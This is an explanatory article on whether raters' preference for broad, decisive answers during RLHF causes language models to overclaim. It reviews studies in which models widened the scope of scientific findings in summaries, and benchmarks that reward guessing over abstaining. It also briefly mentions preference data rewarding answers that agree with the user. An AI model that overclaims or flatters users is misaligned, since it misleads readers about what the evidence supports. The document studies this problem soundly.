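# Rater preference for broad, actionable answers as a cause of overclaiming in language models

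## How human ratings train a language model, and what overclaiming means

A large language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, using patterns it learned from an enormous body of human writing. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT then train the model further, partly by having people read two answers to the same question and pick the one they think is better. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. RLHF did much to turn raw text generators into usable assistants, but it may also have taught them to overclaim, which means to assert more than the available evidence supports.

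Overclaiming may come from the raters, the people who compare the answers. They may prefer answers that sound widely applicable, certain and ready to act on, even when a narrower answer is the correct one. A model tuned on their choices would then learn to produce such answers.

### From a rater's choice to a tuned model

Before this later training, a model only continues text. Lambert (2025) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1 produces George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the numbering of calendar years. Tülu 3, which has had the later training, answers the same prompt in two sentences.

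Developers turn a raw model into an assistant in three steps. They first train it on many questions paired with good answers, until it reliably answers a question instead of continuing the text.

Next they collect preference data by having the model write two answers to a prompt and asking a rater which is better. The rater may be a contractor following long written instructions or an ordinary user who clicks on one of two replies shown side by side. Some forms allow a tie, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the wider field, lists as a third possible outcome. Others ask how much better the winner is. In early work at the AI company Anthropic, raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale with no neutral midpoint. According to Lambert, the researchers still reduced each mark to a win or loss before training on it.

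Developers use the wins and losses to train a second model, the reward model. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small part added at the end that outputs the score instead of the next word.

In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers without a rater reading them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the score only approximates what people want, developers also limit how far the language model moves from its starting point. Some teams skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, but the objective is the same.

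The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The chance that a rater picks A is then

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the scores. It equals one half when the gap is zero and approaches one as the gap grows. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores does not change it.

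Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. Suppose that raters see many pairs in which A is the broader answer and nothing else differs, and that they pick A 58% of the time. If the reward model assigns probability p to A, the average penalty is −0.58 log p − 0.42 log(1 − p), which is smallest when p is 0.58. By the formula, the score gap is then the natural logarithm of 0.58/0.42, so a reward model that fits these raters perfectly adds about 0.32 points to an answer for being broad. A 75% preference would add 1.10 points, and a 90% preference 2.20.

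The same gap can have different causes. A figure of 58% could come from raters who all lean slightly towards breadth, or from a majority who always want it and a minority who never do. Raters may have seen that the broad answer went too far and liked it anyway, or they may have had no way to tell. Lambert adds that the winning answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative. When both answers overclaim, the rater's choice does not show whether they would have preferred a modest answer to either.

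RLHF is a smaller part of training than it was when ChatGPT appeared. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, developers spend a growing share of computing power on rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and that AI systems supply many of the preferences that people once gave. Academic work finds that these synthetic preferences do about as well, yet the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Programs of this kind are little help in judging whether a summary of a medical trial overstates the findings, so training for such judgments still relies largely on preferences, human or artificial.

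### The hypothesis and its premises

The conjecture about raters comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten language models and found that most of the models stated broader conclusions than the originals did. To explain this, they suggested that during RLHF human evaluators "may favour responses that are confident and broadly applicable". Evaluators may give lower ratings to answers that hedge or that are very precise but complex. Models would then learn to prioritize confident fluency over caution.

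They did not test this explanation. They recruited no raters, examined no preference data and compared no model before and after tuning. They also offered another explanation, that new training can disrupt what a model learned earlier. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee also points to the texts that models learn from, since human experts overgeneralize too.

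They did not test this explanation directly, but they predicted that if fine-tuning for helpfulness causes overgeneralization, a model still in development should overgeneralize less than a finished one. ChatGPT-4.5, then available only as a research preview, did overgeneralize less than most of the other new models. This is thin support because it rests on one model, and the "preview" label does not show how much preference tuning that model had received. ChatGPT-4.5 was also unusual in its size. Lambert describes the underlying model as too large to serve to millions of users.

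Spelled out, the hypothesis is a chain of four premises:

1. Raters tend to choose the broader or more decisive of two answers, even when the narrower one is correct.
2. Reward models trained on those choices learn to give broad, decisive answers higher scores.
3. Tuning a language model against those scores enlarges the preference.
4. The result is a substantial part of the overclaiming that people observe in language models.

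Peters and Chin-Yee wrote about confidence and breadth. Actionability belongs with these, because they counted moving from describing a result to recommending something as one kind of broadening.

The words "even when the narrower one is correct" are essential to the first premise, because raters do no harm when they pick a decisive answer that is also right. The premise can hold whether or not raters know that the answer they prefer overclaims. A rater who has read the trial and still prefers the sweeping summary records the same preference as one who has never seen the trial. Clearer instructions might help with the first rater, but the second needs the source.

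The second premise can fail even where the first holds. Real pairs of answers differ in length, layout and tone as well as in scope. If broad answers win because they are easier to read, a reward model may learn to score readability, and a narrow answer in plain words would do just as well. The third premise depends on how strongly developers optimise the model for the reward score and how tightly they restrict changes to it during tuning. The fourth premise is about how much of the overclaiming this process causes, and it does not follow from the other three. Even if raters favour breadth, reward models learn that preference and tuning amplifies it, most overclaiming could still come from the texts on which the models first trained.

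### Why nobody would have noticed

A preference record holds a prompt, two answers and a choice. Developers ask raters which answer is better or more helpful, but the form has no field for whether an answer applied a finding to more people than the evidence covered. Rating instructions do mention correctness. In Lambert's example of a five-point scale, the top grade is for an answer that is correct, clear and notably helpful. But a rater comparing two summaries of a study can check their scope only by reading the study, and few would think to check whether a summary left out a qualifier such as "in this trial".

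Developers know that preference data can favour long answers and heavy formatting. Lambert notes that these biases are easier to detect and correct than subtler ones, such as a preference for answers that agree with the user. Anyone can measure length by counting words, but scope is harder to measure. Peters and Chin-Yee had two experts code the scope of every text by criteria fixed in advance. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, then recoded 100 of them. Agreement was good, with a kappa (a measure that discounts agreement by luck) between 0.79 and 0.95. People can therefore record scope reliably, but they need training and access to the original text.

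Peters remarked in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* that generalization "can seem benign, or even helpful" until one realizes that the meaning has changed. A rater in a hurry would therefore have good reason to reward a broadened answer. Outsiders have little rating data to inspect. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

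### Four ways to overclaim

An answer can go beyond its evidence in scope, in certainty, in precision or in advice.

A claim's scope is the set of people, conditions and times it is said to apply to. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for two signs that a summary had widened that scope. The first is the generic, a present-tense claim about a whole category with no quantifier, such as "parental warmth is protective". The second is a change from past to present tense. In an example from Utrecht University, "The treatment was effective in this study" becomes "The treatment is effective", which turns a report about one group of patients into a claim about patients in general.

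Certainty is how firmly the answer asserts the claim. Writers lower it with hedges such as "might" or "the study suggests". Precision is how fine the detail is, especially in numbers. Advice is the step from what happened to what someone should do. Peters and Chin-Yee counted advice separately, as "action guiding generalization", but their coding did not cover certainty or precision.

One of their examples concerns dulaglutide, a drug for type 2 diabetes that patients inject once a week. *Pediatric diabetes update* describes a trial that enrolled 154 overweight patients aged 10 to 17 with the disease at 46 centres in nine countries. Researchers randomly assigned each patient to a placebo, 0.75 mg or 1.5 mg, and for 26 weeks neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. The main measure was glycated haemoglobin, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months. According to the US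 Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prescribing label, *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, it rose by 0.6 percentage points on placebo and fell by 0.6 on the lower dose and 0.9 on the higher.

The investigators concluded that both doses controlled blood sugar better than placebo through 26 weeks in youths with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they also took metformin or basal insulin, and that the drug did not affect body-mass index. Below is a shortened form of that conclusion, followed by four versions that each overclaim in only one respect.

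| What changes | The conclusion | What the trial does not supply |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Over 26 weeks, weekly dulaglutide at 0.75 mg or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than placebo in youths with type 2 diabetes. | – |
| Scope | Dulaglutide controls blood sugar better than placebo in people with type 2 diabetes. | Adults, children under ten, other doses, a placebo group after week 26 |
| Certainty | It is beyond all doubt that, over 26 weeks, weekly dulaglutide at 0.75 mg or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than placebo in youths with type 2 diabetes. | A second trial with the same result |
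| Precision | Over 26 weeks, weekly dulaglutide at 0.75 mg or 1.5 mg left glycated haemoglobin exactly 1.4 percentage points lower than placebo did in youths with type 2 diabetes. | A margin of error close to zero |
| Advice | Youths with type 2 diabetes should take weekly dulaglutide at 0.75 mg or 1.5 mg for 26 weeks, since it controlled blood sugar better than placebo. | A comparison with other drugs, and a weighing of side effects and cost |

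The figure of 1.4 points is the FDA's estimate for the two doses together. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, is 0.8 to 1.9. An answer that gives both the estimate and the interval is precise and does not overclaim. Comparing the doses requires the same caution. The estimates are 1.2 points for the lower dose and 1.5 for the higher, but their intervals overlap for most of their length, and the trial's planned comparisons were between each dose and placebo, not between the two doses.

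There is least room to exaggerate certainty in this case, because the result was already strong. In other cases, a summary can hedge a claim and still widen its scope. In another example from Peters and Chin-Yee, a trial found more blood clots within 90 days among hip and knee surgery patients on aspirin than among those on enoxaparin. The model began its summary cautiously, with "the study suggests", then wrote that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing such clots after these operations. The hedge lowered the certainty, but the model still widened the scope by omitting the 90-day period and changing the past tense to the present.

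When describing the dulaglutide trial, LLaMA 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in youths with type 2 diabetes. This description keeps the patient group but omits the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with placebo, so its scope is wider. The phrase "treatment option" is also close to advice. When another model used nearly the same words about a surgical procedure, Peters and Chin-Yee listed the sentence among their examples of action guiding claims. LLaMA did not overclaim on precision, because it gave no figures.

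"Safe" is the boldest claim in the sentence. The investigators studied side effects but left safety out of their conclusion. The review *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists for the Treatment of Type 2 Diabetes* reports that 69% of patients had an adverse event on placebo, 75% on the lower dose and 73% on the higher. Stomach trouble was clearly more common on the drug. Eli Lilly, its maker, reported vomiting in 15.5% of treated patients and 3.9% of those on placebo. The trial was too small to reliably detect rare harms. About a hundred participants received dulaglutide during the 26 weeks. If the drug seriously injured one patient in a thousand over that time, there would be a roughly 90% chance of no cases in a trial of this size.

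Yet the model's sentence is close to a claim the FDA accepts. In its March 2026 label, the FDA considers the drug's safety and effectiveness established for patients aged ten and over, as an addition to diet and exercise, but not for younger children. It cites this same trial in support. It also includes a boxed warning about thyroid tumours seen in rats, whose relevance to humans is unknown, and rules the drug out for patients with a personal or family history of one rare thyroid cancer. The broad version in the table has even more support, since the label also reports placebo-controlled trials in which 1,670 adults took dulaglutide.

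Whether a claim is an overclaim therefore depends on the evidence offered for it, so an overclaim can turn out to be true. Peters and Chin-Yee judged summaries against the source text and did not assess whether the text's own generalizations were justified. They reasoned that a user who asks for a summary wants only the claims of that text. This choice is sensible for summaries, but it complicates the first premise, because a rater who knows that the FDA approved dulaglutide for teenagers may prefer the model's sentence for a good reason.

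### Two senses of "specific"

People often contrast broad answers with specific ones, but "specific" has two meanings. An answer may be specific because it applies to few cases, as in "youths with type 2 diabetes, over 26 weeks", which makes the claim weaker, or because it gives fine detail, as in "1.4 percentage points", which makes the claim stronger.

A claim cannot be more probable than another claim it entails, so narrowing a claim's scope makes it safer, while adding detail makes it riskier. "Dulaglutide beats placebo in every group of patients with type 2 diabetes" entails that it does so in youths with the disease, so the claim about youths is the safer one. "Dulaglutide lowered glycated haemoglobin by between 1.3 and 1.5 points" entails that the drug lowered it by some amount, so the more detailed claim is stronger and has more ways of being wrong.

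The investigators' conclusion names the patients, the doses and the period, but not the size of the effect. "Dulaglutide lowers glycated haemoglobin by 1.4 points in type 2 diabetes" gives the size but omits the doses and the period. This second claim sounds more scientific but is much riskier.

An experiment in which people prefer "specific" answers may thus count for or against the hypothesis. The finding contradicts the first premise if the preferred answers were narrower in scope, but it may reveal another route to overclaiming if they contained more figures. Peters and Chin-Yee's conjecture that raters may mark down a "highly precise but complex" answer is ambiguous in the same way. Their argument works if "precise" means carefully limited, but if it means numerically exact, the raters would be marking down the bolder claim.

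Generic statements make overclaiming even harder to judge because they don't specify how many cases they cover. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that "Children like sweets" may refer to some, most or all children. Similarly, a critic can read "Dulaglutide improves blood sugar in type 2 diabetes" as a claim about every patient, while a defender can say it means only that the drug helps some of them.

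A vague answer can cover a wide subject while claiming almost nothing. An example is "Dulaglutide can be a valuable part of diabetes care for many patients, depending on their age, goals and other treatments." This sentence mentions almost everyone and sounds broader than anything the investigators wrote, but no result of their trial could have refuted it. If the drug had done nothing for teenagers, the sentence would still be true, because "many patients" need not include them and "depending on their age" allows for the failure. A rater who prefers this answer to the trial's own conclusion is rewarding vagueness, which is close to the opposite of overclaiming.

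## How far language models overclaim, and causes other than raters

The experiment behind the rater hypothesis measured one kind of overclaiming, the widening of scope. Peters and Chin-Yee took 200 abstracts from eight leading journals, the 25 most recent research papers in each, counting back from December 2023. Four of the journals are medical (*The Lancet*, *The New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*), and the other four, which include *Nature* and *Science*, cover a wider range of research. Peters and Chin-Yee also took 100 full articles on clinical studies from the medical journals. Each article already had a summary in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists report new research to other specialists.

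Ten models summarized these texts, though not every model received every text. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2 were in wide use when the study began in January 2024, and the researchers added six newer models in March 2025. One of their three prompts asked only for a summary, another told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the third told it not to introduce inaccuracies. The models produced 4,300 summaries of abstracts and 600 of articles.

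The coders then classified every text, including the originals, as either "generalized" or "restricted". A text was generalized if at least one of its results was a generic, was in the present tense or recommended an action. The table shows the number of generalized texts among the 100 medical abstracts and among each model's summaries of them.

| Text | Plain request | Step-by-step request | Accuracy request |
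|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

The paper's headline figure, that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized in 26 to 73% of cases, comes from subtracting the first row from the others. DeepSeek's 46 minus 20 gives 26, and LLaMA's 93 minus 20 gives 73. Counting the individual abstracts that went from restricted to generalized gives nearly the same range, 29 to 73%. These three models made the opposite error in at most three abstracts out of a hundred.

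Peters and Chin-Yee report most comparisons as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so an odds ratio can be much larger than the rise in frequency. LLaMA 3.3 had an odds ratio of 39 against the original abstracts, although its plain-request count rose about four and a half times, from 20 to 89. The odds ratio for all the models together was 2.

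For the full articles, the odds that a summary contained a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the *Journal Watch* specialists (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The specialists' summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles on this measure. Two thirds of the machine summaries in this comparison came from GPT-4 Turbo and the rest from ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, so the figure does not cover Claude or LLaMA. The specialists are also a stricter standard than some other human summarizers might be. As Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge, university press officers have stronger reasons to hype a finding and may broaden it more often.

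Asking for accuracy raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.90 compared with the plain request (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's count of generalized conclusions rose from 46 to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, falling from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this explanation. Summary length may also explain it. One generalized sentence is enough for a text to count as generalized, so if a request for accuracy leads to a longer summary, the model has more chances to write one.

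Temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word, also made a difference. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at zero, where the model almost always produces the most likely next word, than at 0.7. This counts somewhat against the rater hypothesis, because tuning makes the wording that raters favour more likely. If tuning had made broad wording the most likely output, that wording should appear most reliably at zero. The lower rate suggests that the most likely wording was often the careful one. But only 400 summaries used a temperature of zero, and none came from the chat websites that most people use.

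### Tense, breadth and advice

A generic is by definition in the present tense, and recommendations usually are too, so the coders' two groups differ mainly in whether any result is stated in the present tense. Peters and Chin-Yee list the changes by type for the four older models. In all eight combinations of model and request, the number of abstracts that became generalized equals the number that moved from past to present tense. GPT-3.5 Turbo has 23 of each under the plain request, and GPT-4 Turbo has 41 of each.

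A summary of the dulaglutide trial would thus count as an overgeneralization if it changed "controlled" to "controls", even if it kept the patients, doses and period. A summary that left out the doses and period might not count if it stayed in the past tense. The headline rates are therefore a rough guide to how much the models broadened the findings.

Besides changing tense, the models broadened claims by shifting to generics, which was the most frequent change. Under the plain request, LLaMA 2 introduced generics in 53 of 200 abstracts, GPT-4 Turbo in 51, GPT-3.5 Turbo in 31 and Claude 2 in 13.

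The models rarely turned a description into a recommendation. Under the plain request, each of the four older models did so in three to six of 200 abstracts. The highest count was ten, or 5%, when GPT-4 Turbo received the accuracy request. Over all eight combinations of model and request, the models dropped recommendations more often than they added them, 58 times against 40. Peters and Chin-Yee give no such breakdown for the newer models. Their study is therefore much stronger evidence that models broaden claims than that they add advice, at least when asked to summarize. It did not test models that were asked for advice.

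The broadening also occurred almost entirely in summaries of medical papers, at least with the older models. Of the 200 original abstracts, 108 were already generalized: 20 of the 100 medical ones and 88 of the 100 from other journals. Under the plain request, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 88 generalized summaries of the 100 non-medical abstracts, GPT-4 Turbo 91, LLaMA 2 83 and Claude 2 86. There was little room to rise above 88, but two of the four models fell below it. Leading medical journals often prefer to report results in the past tense. The models' summaries of medical papers moved from that careful style towards the one other scientists already use.

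These figures also show a drawback of using the source text as the standard. A model that copies an unwarranted generic from *Science* is not counted as overgeneralizing, while a model that broadens a medical result is, even if ten other trials support the broader claim. The figures therefore don't measure how many of the broadened claims were false.

### The preview model and the Claude models

The counts lend little support to Peters and Chin-Yee's argument from ChatGPT-4.5, the research preview. ChatGPT-4.5 received only the plain request and produced 41 generalized summaries, well below ChatGPT-4o's 65 and LLaMA 3.3's 89. But several finished models had similar or lower counts: DeepSeek had 46, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 40, the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo 34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31. The preview's unfinished state therefore need not be the reason for its result.

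The trend over time is better evidence that tuning causes overclaiming. LLaMA went from 51 to 89 between versions, and Claude from 19 to 31 and then 40. ChatGPT-4o was worse than GPT-4 Turbo. If developers were optimizing harder for helpfulness over this period, the hypothesis predicts such a rise. But much else about the models changed too, including their size and training text.

The three Claude models are the main exception in the paper, which reports that none of them differed significantly from the original abstracts. It lists ChatGPT-4.5 among the six models that did, but that model's result was close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference, was 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5 and 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee had set a threshold of 0.025 to allow for running several analyses, and by that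 standard neither model differed significantly from the abstracts.

A model with a non-significant result may still have overgeneralized. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened 22 of the 100 medical abstracts and narrowed two. If it had been equally likely to err in either direction, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 25,000 times. The regression also had to estimate the effects of temperature, request and repetition, and its estimate for each model had a wide margin of error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 14 abstracts and narrowed three under the plain request. Only Claude 2 showed no lean towards broadening, with ten broadened and 13 narrowed out of 200. The later Claude models did overgeneralize, though less than most competing models.

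That difference between companies is a problem for any explanation that relies on raters alone. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also used raters' choices to train its models. If raters everywhere like broad answers, their preference might give every tuned model some tendency to overclaim, but it cannot explain why, under the accuracy request, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened eight abstracts and LLaMA 3.3 broadened 73. Perhaps Anthropic's raters followed stricter instructions, or the company optimized less strongly for their approval. It may also have added training that didn't involve raters. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities because it compared finished models whose training the researchers could not see.

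### Other reasons a summary might broaden

The simplest rival explanation is imitation. Scientists often state results as generics, even when their samples are small, and a model that learned from their papers would do the same. If imitation is the cause, a raw model should already broaden its summaries before raters compare its answers, and tuning should add little. Summaries should also drift towards the usual style of scientific writing, whatever the style of the source. The older models' medical summaries fit the second prediction. Imitation does not easily explain why newer models broadened more, unless the text they learned from had also changed.

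A later experiment, reported in *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), offers a clue to how imitation might work. In it, 432 people and two more recent models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, rated 18 one-sentence research conclusions on five-point scales for how widely they applied and how credible they were. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge. The researchers collected 50 sets of responses from each model, starting a new chat for each response so that earlier ones could not influence it.

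ChatGPT-5 rated the scope of generics 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek rated it 0.53 points higher. The gaps in credibility ratings were larger, at 1.05 and 0.69 points. For conclusions in the past tense, the gaps in scope ratings widened to about 0.45 and 0.81 points. If a model already rates "was effective" as a claim about people in general, rewriting it as "is effective" makes little difference to the model's rating of its scope.

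Peters and colleagues suggest that this overrating may be why models use so many generics in summaries. Their explanation does not show where the overrating came from. The models could have learned it from scientific papers or from raters. The researchers also mention that developers may tune models to trust scientific sources, as a guard against misinformation. This last cause would not require any rater to prefer broad claims.

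They also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 26 of its 50 responses, often explaining that it was easy for non-experts to interpret and use. Raters might reward something close to this kind of helpfulness, but a model's explanation of its choice is weak evidence about its training. DeepSeek chose the generic only twice, which is again hard to explain by a preference that all raters share.

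Another possibility is that models draw on other studies in their training data. DeepSeek often cited related findings or scientific consensus to justify its ratings. A model trained on reports of the adult trials of dulaglutide might describe a trial in teenagers more broadly because the broader claim is well supported. An experimenter could test this with abstracts about invented drugs. Broadening that comes from outside knowledge should disappear with these abstracts, while a habit learned from raters should remain.

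Short length may also cause summaries to overclaim, because qualifiers take up space. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that a concise answer may be of little use to a reader who cannot see the context behind it. They want AI literature tools to report how much information the tools removed and how much of it the reader can recover. They do not test their argument experimentally, but if it is right, overclaiming should grow as the word limit shrinks, in human writers as well as in models that no rater has influenced.

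Pressure for brevity could well explain why a model leaves out "through 26 weeks", but it does not explain a change of tense well, since "controls" is barely shorter than "controlled". The *Journal Watch* specialists were also condensing whole articles, yet they did not broaden the claims significantly.

Peters and Chin-Yee's own alternative explanation is that new training disrupts older skills. If so, any heavy retraining should broaden summaries, even if it used only computer code or mathematics and involved no raters. Comparing copies of one model after different kinds of training would separate this cause from the rater hypothesis, which comparing ChatGPT with Claude does not do.

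### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also judge their models by benchmarks, standard sets of questions that a program can mark. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the usual marking scheme encourages models to make things up. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining, even when the guess has only a 5% chance of being right.

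The paper proves a more general version of this. Suppose a model cannot tell which of several possible answer keys the marker is using, and every key gives zero to an abstention and one point to at least one real answer. Some real answer must then have an average score above zero, so abstaining is never the best choice. Of the influential benchmarks the paper reviews, only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and the credit is minimal.

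This explanation does not depend on raters. If it is right, a developer who starts penalizing wrong answers should see fewer guesses, even if the preference data stay the same. But the two causes can work together. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks with all-or-nothing marking, and separately criticizes RLHF for rewarding confident responses whether or not they are correct.

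Rewards for guessing are a less natural explanation for overclaiming in summaries. LLaMA 3.3 left the doses and the 26-week period out of its sentence on dulaglutide even though it had the abstract and didn't need to guess. At most, a grader who checks only the main answer fails to reward a model for keeping the qualifiers.

### What is known about newer models

All ten models in the 2025 experiment are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated it on the leading models of late 2026. The closest study, *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026), had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 200 clinical trials for healthcare providers, patients and payers, producing 1,800 summaries. Unsupported claims were the main fault in all three models, including the newer Claude. However, this category covers more than errors of scope, since it would include a made-up side effect as well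 as a missing patient group.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, provides recent figures on guessing. It tests models on factual questions in fields such as health, law and software engineering. Its main score rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong ones, but not refusals. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. A model with 90 correct answers, six wrong ones and four refusals would have a rate of 60%, although only 6% of its responses were wrong.

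On the version of the test the firm introduced in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model in these results.

The overall index that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October still rewards knowledge more than restraint. Accuracy on this test counts for 10% of a model's score, and avoiding wrong answers counts for 5%.

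Guessing is a different fault from overbroad scope, and a model may be prone to one without the other. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, about 22% of its answers were wrong, which makes its hallucination rate nearly 70%. Yet its developer's older models stayed closest to their sources in the 2025 experiment. Nor can we tell from Gemini 4 Argon's 4% rate whether it would keep "through 26 weeks" in a summary of the dulaglutide trial.

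## Whether readers value broad claims above narrow ones

The models in the 2025 experiment broadened findings mostly by putting them in the present tense and turning them into generics. If raters taught them this habit, people comparing two answers must tend to pick the broader one when little else separates them. Psychologists have studied how readers react to broad wording for years, mostly without AI in mind. They usually measure how widely readers think a claim applies or how important it sounds. They seldom test which of two wordings readers prefer, although that is closer to a rater's task.

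Scope also has to stay apart from certainty, since a reader could like breadth and dislike certainty, or the reverse.

### Why people accept generics so easily

People accept a generic statement as true even when it has many exceptions. *How scientists communicate* (DeJesus, 2020) gives the example "lions have manes", which adults and children endorse although lionesses have none. To find out how few cases a generic needs, Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010) ran experiments with sentences about invented animals, such as "Lorches have purple feathers", so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge.

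Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022) describe the method's two tasks in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*. Some participants learn what share of lorches have purple feathers and judge whether the sentence "Lorches have purple feathers" is true. Others read the sentence and estimate the share. In the 2010 experiments, people often accepted the sentence when only 10% or 30% of lorches had purple feathers, but those who started from the sentence inferred that more than 90% had them. Clelland and Haigh (2025) note in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* that this mismatch did not appear when the sentence began with "most".

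Readers can therefore take a generic statement to mean more than the writer intended. If a drug helps 30% of the patients in a trial, a writer can say "the drug helps patients" and few people would call the sentence false. But a reader who knows nothing else about the drug may conclude that it helps nearly everyone.

For the rater hypothesis, how readily people accept generic claims may matter more than how broadly they interpret them. A rater who checks whether each answer is correct will often pass the broad one, because a generic claim rarely looks wrong. Broad wording could then spread through preference data even if no rater liked it, as long as raters didn't penalize it and chose the broad answer for some other quality, such as being shorter or easier to read.

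The 90% figure does not hold for subjects that readers know something about. Clelland and Haigh showed people real headlines such as "Plasma Therapy Helps Critically Ill Covid-19 Patients" and asked what percentage of such patients would benefit. The average answer across all the generic headlines was 54%. Most adults know that treatments often fail, but nobody has any experience of lorches that would make them doubt a claim about them.

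### Broad findings sound more important

Psychologists usually use generics when they summarize their results. DeJesus, Callanan, Solis and Gelman examined 1,149 articles that 11 psychology journals published in 2015 and 2016. According to UC Santa Cruz (2019), Callanan's university, 89% of the articles summarized their results with at least one generic. Articles with large samples were no more likely to do so than articles with small ones. Most articles did not report detailed demographic information about the participants, which would have helped readers judge how far the results might extend.

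Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee (2024), in *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, found a similar pattern in medicine. About half of the studies in four leading journals generalized beyond the population studied, with no sign that these studies had larger or more diverse samples than the others. Generics appeared in 76.6% of the texts from *The Lancet* but only 11.8% of those from *JAMA*, probably more because of house style than the strength of the trials. In both fields, then, broad wording gives readers little indication of how broad the evidence is.

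DeJesus and colleagues next tested how the wording affects readers. In their Studies 2 to 4, 1,578 participants, some recruited online and some college students, read short summaries of psychological findings in generic or narrower wording. One summary was about dysphoria, a state of low mood and unease. The generic version was "People with dysphoria are less sensitive to positive information in the environment." The narrowest version used "some people" and "were" instead of "people" and "are", and ended with "under certain circumstances".

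Readers judged the findings more important when they were stated in generic form. They also judged them more generalizable and more conclusive, but only in some of the experiments, as Clelland and Haigh point out. Participants in Study 2 answered questions about importance and also guessed how many people had taken part and what percentage of people in the world would show the effect.

The dysphoria example changes three things at once, so it can't show which of them readers noticed. Studies 3a to 3d compared generics with plain past-tense summaries and found no difference in perceived importance. The difference reappeared in Study 4a, where participants saw two versions of the same summary and chose the more important one.

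Clelland and Haigh ran a similar test with 18 real news headlines about health research, all of them generics that reported a benefit. They wrote two more versions of each. "Stroke Patients Recover Arm Use With Virtual Reality," for example, became "Stroke Patients Recovered" in one version and "Some Stroke Patients Recover" in the other. Each of 101 adults read every headline once, six in each wording. Before collecting data, Clelland and Haigh predicted that the generic would come out ahead of both alternatives.

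| What readers judged (average) | Generic ("helps") | Past tense ("helped") | Qualified ("helps some") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance, from 0 to 7 | 5.43 | 5.54 | 5.27 |
| Likelihood that the finding extends to people from diverse backgrounds, from 0 to 7 | 4.84 | 4.86 | 4.72 |
| Size of the study, in seven bands | 4.14 | 4.11 | 3.96 |
| Share of the group who would benefit | 54.2% | 55.0% | 50.0% |

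Adding "some" lowered readers' ratings of importance and their estimates of the study's size and the share of people who would benefit. The drops were statistically reliable but small. Importance fell by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. On the question about diverse backgrounds, no two wordings differed reliably after correction for multiple comparisons.

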